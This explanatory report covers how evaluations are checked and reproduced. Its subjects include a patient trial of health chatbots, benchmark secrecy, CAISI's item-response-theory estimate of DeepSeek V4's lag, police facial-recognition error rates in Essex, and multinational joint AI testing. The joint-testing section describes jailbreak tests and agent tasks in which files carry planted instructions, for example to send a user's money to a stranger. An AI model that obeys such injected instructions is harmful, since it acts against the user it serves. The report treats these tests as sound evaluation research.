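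The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants read a description as if the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The team collected 600 responses for each of the four groups between August and October 2024.

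When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. If a third of the participants using models named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

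Much of the information got lost in the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. People also struggled to recognise good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose to report were correct only slightly more often. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

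Command R+ had the lowest score when tested alone but most often mentioned a relevant condition to participants. The margins of error were about six points for each model, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, a buyer could not safely have used the scores of models tested alone to choose a chatbot for patients.

Common substitutes for testing with people also failed. The team tested the models on related questions from medical licensing exams, and in some cases scores above 80% corresponded to success rates below 20% among participants. The team also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario showed no relationship to those of real people.

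All three models are now old, but a trial co-author says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. One of these studies, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026), used written cases to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to a summary in *CARE-Bench* (2026), the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

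In a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models, but that all three made major safety errors and sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports the opposite weakness in another study, where only a few of the models tested, including GPT-5, ever advised people to treat themselves at home.

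These later studies show that newer models still make mistakes on written cases, but no patients took part, so it remains unclear whether people now get more help from the models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a prepared case and what a patient says. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. A newer chatbot might ask better ones, but testing that would require another trial with people.

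### Public and private test sets

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether to publish their questions. Anyone can check and rerun a public test, but its questions can leak into training data. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk, but then everyone else has to trust the people who run the test. Outsiders have questioned that trust partly because OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark.

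An unfair selection of questions can decide the winner. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two equally good models that each solve half of a large set of problems. If the organisers keep only the problems that model A solves and model B fails, A will score 100% and B will score zero. B's developer could expose this if the questions were public, but would find it much harder if they were secret.

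The group proposes a system called PeerBench, which would keep questions secret at first and publish them later. Contributors would write new questions and, before a test, publish a hash of the questions and answers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Every model would then take the test in the same sealed computing environment, which would log its inputs and outputs. After each round, the organisers would release some questions for inspection and never use them for scoring again. Outsiders could then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the questions after seeing the results.

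PeerBench would still require some trust. Outsiders would discover a bad question only after it had affected a ranking, and a hash cannot show that the questions were fair. Companies that keep their weights secret would also have to either put the weights in the sealed environment or receive the questions on their own computers, where they could record the questions. The group has built a prototype and presents PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks, not a replacement.

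A less ambitious project, Every Eval Ever, tries to make existing results comparable. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model to differences in the software that ran and graded the test. Every Eval Ever records in a standard format who ran a test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how to interpret the score. Contributors can also include the model's answer to each question.

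The project's database covers about 2,200 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. In its records, model providers named the platform that ran their model only 2% of the time and disclosed important settings less than a quarter of the time. The team also reran tests from HELM, and most results agreed with the official scores. It traced the disagreements to faults in the procedure.

Every Eval Ever cannot make a company reveal its settings, and contributors may leave fields blank. But when two records conflict, the database keeps both, so readers can see which settings differ or are missing.

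## How have researchers checked governments' claims about AI?

On 1 May 2026, the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The two sides had chosen different tests, so their estimates could differ this much without either falsifying a score.

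Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 and test it again. British police forces' claims about facial recognition are harder to check, because the police control the cameras, the watchlists and most of the footage.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. A common version is:

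P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, the chance rises to 73% for a student one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a student two units above it.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. It uses a variant called the one-parameter logistic model, which leaves out *a* and so assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The agency chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. The drawback is that a faulty task, which weak models pass nearly as often as strong ones, counts as much as a good one.

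A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. The models do not all have to take the same tests, because the method estimates how hard each task is. CAISI could therefore put 16 benchmarks and 35 models on one chart, including older models that had taken older tests. It gave the five fields equal weight and converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

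DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

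The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's score extends 28 points in each direction. If the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or about 57 points a month, 28 points represents only about half a month of progress. CAISI gave no interval for the eight-month figure, which also depends on how well a trend line describes a handful of leading models. But the largest uncertainty comes from the choice of tests.

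| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyberattack) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
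| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about two months before CAISI's evaluation. DeepSeek V4 matched or slightly beat it on the five science and maths tests, and those results alone would support DeepSeek's view. Most of the difference comes from three other tests, on which DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. The cyberattack score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

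Two of those three tests are private. DeepSeek may have done worse on them because its training data included some of the public questions, or because it is weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the estimated lag behind American models can vary for a single Chinese model. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 across all fields, a lag of six months. In cyberattack alone, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. The July assessment also left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had trailed most, and added a new cyberattack test, so the change from eight months in May to six in July does not show that China caught up by two months.

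Prompts mattered as well. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the maths tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

### Can outsiders trust the eight months?

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2's private questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation. Secrecy protects both sets from contamination, but it also means that most researchers cannot use two of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst.

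CAISI's political position is another reason to scrutinize it. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The administration has since renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

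Several of CAISI's choices make deliberate bias less likely. It reported that it had chosen its tests in advance, which would have kept it from dropping those on which DeepSeek did well. Outsiders can confirm this only if the tester publishes the list, or a hash of it, beforehand. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result to rule out a faulty installation. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. An agency that only wanted to embarrass DeepSeek would have had little reason to include that.

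The July assessment does favour the American models in one way. CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse tasks. This makes sense for measuring what American companies can build, but the result overstates what an ordinary customer can get from those models.

The agency's omissions can also mislead. It used to test how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the agency no longer published such results. He also estimated that the gap in technical ability could be three to six months.

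News reports sometimes overstated the evaluation's findings. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the May results as evidence that Chinese models were falling further behind. A single measurement of an eight-month lag cannot show whether the gap is growing, and CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

### Other estimates of the gap

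Nobody has published a full rerun of CAISI's evaluation, but other researchers have estimated related gaps with their own data. For example, the research group Epoch AI has estimated how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed ones.

That gap is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. The two are easy to confuse because leading open models, such as GLM-5.2, are often Chinese. But a better open model from an American company would narrow the gap between open and closed models without changing the gap between the two countries.

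Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared the two countries using ratings instead of months. It put the leading American model only about 3% ahead of the leading Chinese one on Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes. On a rating of 1,500, 3% is 45 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage is not very meaningful, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to less than 2% without changing any votes. Voters may also see little difference between two models on everyday questions even if only one can carry out a long programming task.

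A lag measured in months also depends on the test date. It is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model, then grows by a month every month until the next release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 when it was new. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

An estimate can also rest on very little data. The July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3 on the trend chart using one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it gave the estimate a wider confidence interval.

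CAISI and Khanna both estimate that Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones. The small gap puzzles some people in the field. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an essay on Chinese laboratories, says that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

### Two true error rates

A live facial recognition system compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software scores how similar two faces are and alerts an officer if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more of the people on the watchlist.

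Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software detects eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, so about ten of its 18 alerts are wrong. The police can truthfully report a false-alert rate of 0.01%, while a critic can point out that 56% of the alerts are wrong.

The first figure is the number of errors divided by the number of people who walked past, and the second is the number of errors divided by the number of alerts. The second depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there were 100 of them and the software detected 80, only about 11% of the alerts would be wrong at the same false-alert rate. A member of the public wondering how likely the system is to flag them needs the first figure, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second.

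The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, disagreed with academics about how to measure errors in its early trials of facial recognition. Researchers who observed six of the trials could confirm only eight of the system's 42 matches as correct. The Met instead divided the number of errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

Cardiff University evaluated South Wales Police's trials in 2018. In its test, the software recognised the right person about 76% of the time, but it slowed down or crashed in dense crowds. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), from the University of Cambridge, reviewed both forces' trials using a scorecard that covers much more than the software's accuracy.

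Yeung (2025), in *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, compared trials of live facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. According to Computer Weekly, the study concluded that the trials had not produced clear evidence of operational benefits. The Metropolitan Police has since published more results. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations and a fall in crime in Croydon, south London. But the Met chose Croydon partly because crime there was high, and an unusually high crime rate often falls without any new technology. A researcher would need to compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras to show that the cameras caused the fall.

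### The Cambridge study for Essex Police

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force later reported one false match in more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force had justified its threshold with tests of another company's software. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute that tests facial recognition, had no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited.

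Counting false matches also does not measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist. The force deletes data on faces that do not match, and it told its ethics committee that it could not determine whom the software had missed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). To measure misses, researchers have to send people they know are on the watchlist past the cameras.

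The University of Cambridge tested facial recognition for Essex Police in 2025, in one of three studies by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that 188 actors walked past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford. At the force's normal threshold of 55, the system detected 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Among them, it was more likely to detect men than women, and significantly more likely to detect Black participants than others.

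False alerts were rare, but four of the six involved Black people. Black participants made up 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If every observation were equally likely to produce a false alert, four or more of the six would involve Black people only about 3% of the time. This assumes the alerts were independent, but one person who resembles someone on the list may set off several. The Cambridge researchers called the finding suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right for six events.

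Another of the three studies looked at crime. Big Brother Watch reports that it found no noticeable effect during or after deployments.

### A second test with a different answer

Essex Police stopped using the system after 26 August 2025 and waited for a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the full design. The laboratory used video that the Met had helped to collect in London and Cardiff in 2022, when 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past cameras up to about ten times each. It ran the recordings through Corsight's software with the participants' photographs mixed into roughly 180,000 police custody images. It then ran the recordings again without those photographs to count false alerts.

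| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Setting | Live police vans in Chelmsford | Recordings from London and Cardiff |
| Detected at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| False alerts | 6 | 7 at threshold 55 |
| Difference in detection by ethnicity | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

The large gap in detection rates could come from the test conditions. NPL matched people against good photographs taken the same day, whereas a police watchlist may contain old or poor ones. All of NPL's recordings also came from a bright, sunny day. Differences in weather, camera position or software version could also have contributed. According to its minutes, the county's ethics committee advised the force to bring Cambridge and NPL together to find out why their results differed. Essex Police's *Live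 Facial Recognition* (2026), its public explanation of the two studies, says that both showed the software performing "at a high level". It gives neither detection rate and does not explain the difference.

The studies' findings on ethnicity differ less than their headlines suggest. NPL also found that the software detected Black men most often (94.3%) and white men least often (86.5%). That gap is about three times its standard error, but comparing the highest and lowest of six groups tends to produce a large gap even by chance. NPL therefore tested all six together and found a difference that chance would produce about 15% of the time. More Black participants also attended on the day with the best detection rate, which explains part of the gap. The test established neither that the groups differ nor that they are equal.

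NPL has even less evidence on false alerts. Its seven false alerts came from only three people, which the laboratory says is too few to reveal differences between groups. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the differences became statistically significant. The software wrongly flagged Black women on 2.67% of their walks and never wrongly flagged a white participant.

These rates apply to a watchlist of 180,000 images, which NPL made far larger than any real one to produce enough errors to study. A face has fewer chances of a false match on a shorter list, so the laboratory divided the overall rate by 10 for a list of 18,000 images and by 100 for a list of 1,800. It observed seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, or 0.17%, and extrapolated from this to its published rates of one in 5,700 and one in 57,000. The observed rate had a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the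 true rate could be much lower or more than twice as high.

The laboratory's verdict of "equitable" also depends on the length of the list. The laboratory called the software inequitable if a difference between groups was statistically significant and the worst-affected group's false-alert rate was above one in 1,000. At threshold 50, the software failed with a list of 18,000 and passed with a list of 1,800, although the underlying errors were the same.

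Police have used an earlier NPL study in a similar way. In 2023, the laboratory published tests of NEC's NeoFace software, which the Met and South Wales Police use. According to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*, the two forces commissioned the study, took part in it, and cited it when they resumed facial recognition. ID Tech reports that the study found a false-match rate of one in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6, and a significant racial imbalance at 0.58 and below. The Met has claimed that the study found no statistically significant bias. The criminologist Pete Fussey objected that the study had produced too few false matches at the Met's settings to support that claim.

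NPL does report bias when its tests produce enough errors to measure it. It tested the software that officers use to search the police national database for a match to an existing photograph. At a low threshold, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the AI Incident Database.

### What Essex Police did next

The force asked policing's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, to interpret the two studies. Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55. Taylor advised against going below 50 or above 55. Lowering it to 51 would detect 1.7% more people on the watchlist, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23% rise in false alerts. The 0.23% figure appears to come from NPL's list of 180,000 images. Essex's watchlists contain around 2,300, so the rise would be about one extra false alert per 34,000 faces, which makes the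 choice between 51 and 55 closer than the two percentages suggest. The force kept its threshold at 55.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, Corsight announced that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. NPL's rate, adjusted for a watchlist of 2,300, would predict about eight. Software changes may explain the difference, since Essex Police says that it now rejects poor-quality images and that Corsight has worked to reduce the disparity. NPL's estimate may also have been too high. By the rule of three, no false alerts in 353,000 independent trials would put the rate below about one in 118,000. If officers recorded every false alert, this is good evidence about the false-alert rate, but it doesn't show whether the system still misses about half the people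 it is looking for.

Essex Police also makes mistakes with these numbers on its website. It gives the risk of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500. The force has combined the rate for a list of 180,000 images with the rate for a list of 1,800. On the same page, it reports scanning 108,000 faces in 76 deployments, although it had earlier counted more than 383,000 match attempts in half as many deployments. It may have counted different things, but a reader can't calculate a reliable error rate without knowing what each figure counts.

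### Who could repeat the tests

| | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | Cambridge on Essex Police | NPL on Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The US government, which runs CAISI | Essex Police | National policing bodies, with Essex Police |
| Who held what a checker needs | Anyone can download the model; CAISI and the ARC Prize Foundation hold the private questions | Essex Police controls the vans and watchlists | Police hold the custody images and the participants' identities |
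| Could someone else rerun it? | Seven of the nine tests | Only a new version, with the force's help | Only with permission to use the police data |

Bodies with an interest in the result initiated all three evaluations. The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, and Essex Police wanted to keep using its cameras. But a commissioned study can still produce an unwelcome result. The Cambridge researchers reported a bias that led the force to stop using the cameras for more than seven months.

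The cases differ more in how easily outsiders can check the results. A university group that doubts the eight-month estimate can run DeepSeek V4 on the seven public tests, add its own tests and publish a different estimate without asking CAISI or DeepSeek. NPL's recordings can also be reused, and the laboratory has already used them to test both NEC's and Corsight's software. But the recordings show identifiable people, and the watchlist contains custody photographs of about 116,000 individuals, so the police cannot simply put the data online. A group repeating the Cambridge study could hire its own actors but would still need Essex Police to provide the van.

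## What does joint testing by several countries achieve?

In joint testing, several institutions plan and run the same evaluation together, so they can compare code and records when their results disagree. By contrast, Cambridge researchers and the National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's facial recognition software separately, and outsiders can only guess why their detection rates differed so much.

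The main group for joint AI testing by countries is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the renamed Network now concentrates on the science of evaluation. It has published three joint testing exercises.

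| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Six, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | Ten | Nine |
| Subjects | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, cyberattack | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattack |

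Government bodies run the Network, and university researchers take part through them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that the country drew on the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, the public research agency CSIRO and others for the February exercise. Australia used the same groups in July, but the department does not specify who did what. Japan's National Institute of Informatics created the dataset that supplied 48 of the February prompts.

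The International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out to improve testing methods, not to judge the models. Its summary of the February exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. The Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the July exercise aimed for better testing methods, "not ranking models".

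### How a second team finds a mistake

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B on the word problems in GSM8K. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

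The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of each reply and how long a reply could be. A correct solution can score zero if a tight length limit cuts the model off before it reaches the answer, or if badly written software misses an answer that is there. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

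Singapore alone would have had little reason to doubt a score as believable as 89.9%. A margin of error would not have revealed the problem either. The teams also used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, so a fault in one would not automatically have affected every result.

Teams can get different scores from the same model without any of them making a mistake. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The American team had asked the model to reason and had spent longer improving its prompt. All three scores could be correct for the instructions used, so the Network recommended documenting these choices and looking at the range of results.

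In February 2025 the members agreed on prompts and software before they started the cyberattack tests, and this saved time later. But if a shared set-up has a fault, every team using it may get the same wrong score. Australia and Japan checked the language tests somewhat independently by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese prompts on slightly different systems.

### What native speakers noticed

The February report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran them through both models, a third model judged the replies, and people who knew each language checked the judgements. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

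The judge's ratings differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often passed replies that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about DNA testing it. The model explained how and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the reply, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

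Translation could also change whether a request was harmful. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what its designers intended.

The exercise has had some influence on industry. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up, cites it when discussing how safety training can weaken in other languages.

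### Agents in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one on leaks and fraud and one on cyberattacks.

To test for leaks and fraud, Singapore ran two models, A and B, as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as an email program that sent nothing. The tests produced 2,808 records of everything the agents did, including their reasoning and tool calls. Two other models, C and D, judged the records, and people annotated them too.

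The tasks were of three types. In some, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the planted instruction failed. The remaining requests were harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. In these cases, the agent had to finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

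Agent A passed an average of about 46% of tasks and agent B about 23%. These rates do not show how often the agents behaved dangerously, because refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools also counted as a failure. Records that the annotators could not assess stayed in the total, which lowered the pass rates further. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

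An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. Agent B leaked less in Farsi than in English, but Canada's analysts suspected that it was just worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Differences between languages are also hard to interpret because different institutes annotated different languages. On 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, annotators passed what appears to be the same agent four times in English and all 13 times in Kiswahili. That gap may reflect differences between the annotators as much as differences in the agent's behaviour. Each figure also came from a single run. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a standard error of about four points.

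### When a judge gets the right total

The judges disagreed with people more often than in February. Judge C's disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% depending on the language, and judge D's from 23% to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates in most categories. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes treated an agent as safe because it had paused to ask a question partway through a harmful task, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

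Japan's results for one agent in English show how misleading an overall pass rate can be. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, they are:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
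| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge's total matches the human total exactly, at 56%. But the judge passed 15 more harmful requests than people did and 15 fewer tasks with planted instructions, so it disagreed with them on at least 30 tasks. A developer who checked only the total would have missed these errors. France's team argued for reporting each type of task separately and, ideally, writing separate instructions for the judge for each type.

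### Translating tools and choosing settings

Translating a tool is harder than translating a question, because a tool is a short program. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the program, the tool breaks and the agent appears to have failed. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated people's names into English and the tool needed an exact match, while the other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. The members mostly followed local programming habits, so Canada left tool names in English in its Farsi version. Singapore's Hindi version replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

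In the cyberattack strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that no other members ran these tests. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts per puzzle, and changed one setting at a time.

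Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the lower limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, mostly because it kept repeating itself. Removing the Python tool made little difference because the agents ran Python from the command line instead.

The puzzles also had faults. One puzzle's instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. Some of these puzzles were still solvable, so the search does not show how many failures the environment caused.

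The report also contains a mistake that its many contributors did not catch. Its detailed results show that model E did worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On one benchmark, the average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The report's closing recommendations attribute the decline to model F, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this in its summary. Several separate analyses in the report show the decline in model E, so the recommendations probably reverse the names.

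### The 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators who reuse existing tests and have software or a model grade the answers. It doesn't cover red-teaming, how to interpret results, or agents, which were the subject of the Network's largest exercise.

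The document advises evaluators to choose a benchmark only after writing down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. It also recommends checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample, starting with small runs, and keeping full logs with the model version, the provider and every setting.

It also tells them to divide the questions into three separate groups, with two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the set for improving their prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit the questions they report. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. If a model gets 80% of a 200-question benchmark right, a final group of 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, twice that of the full set. The document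 gives its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark may need a different split.

Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a cloud provider may be running a compressed or badly configured copy of the model. This check might have exposed Singapore's error in the pilot. The comparison is harder to interpret when the evaluator is testing the developer's claim, because a false claim and a faulty set-up can produce the same discrepancy. An evaluator who stops debugging once the scores match will tend to confirm the published scores.

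The guidance calls for repeated trials, human checks and careful records, all of which cost money. It does not specify which of these an evaluator with few resources should do first, and many university groups would need to know that.

### Taking part and being in control

Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, with the tools to go with them, and Singapore ran them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask what this division of work means for a country that wants to test AI on its own terms. The group, which includes researchers from Oxford and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, proposes a framework called PAAI, after four things to examine:

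- Power: who designs the test, and who controls the computers, data, money and models it needs.
- Access: the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy: whether the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place it is about.
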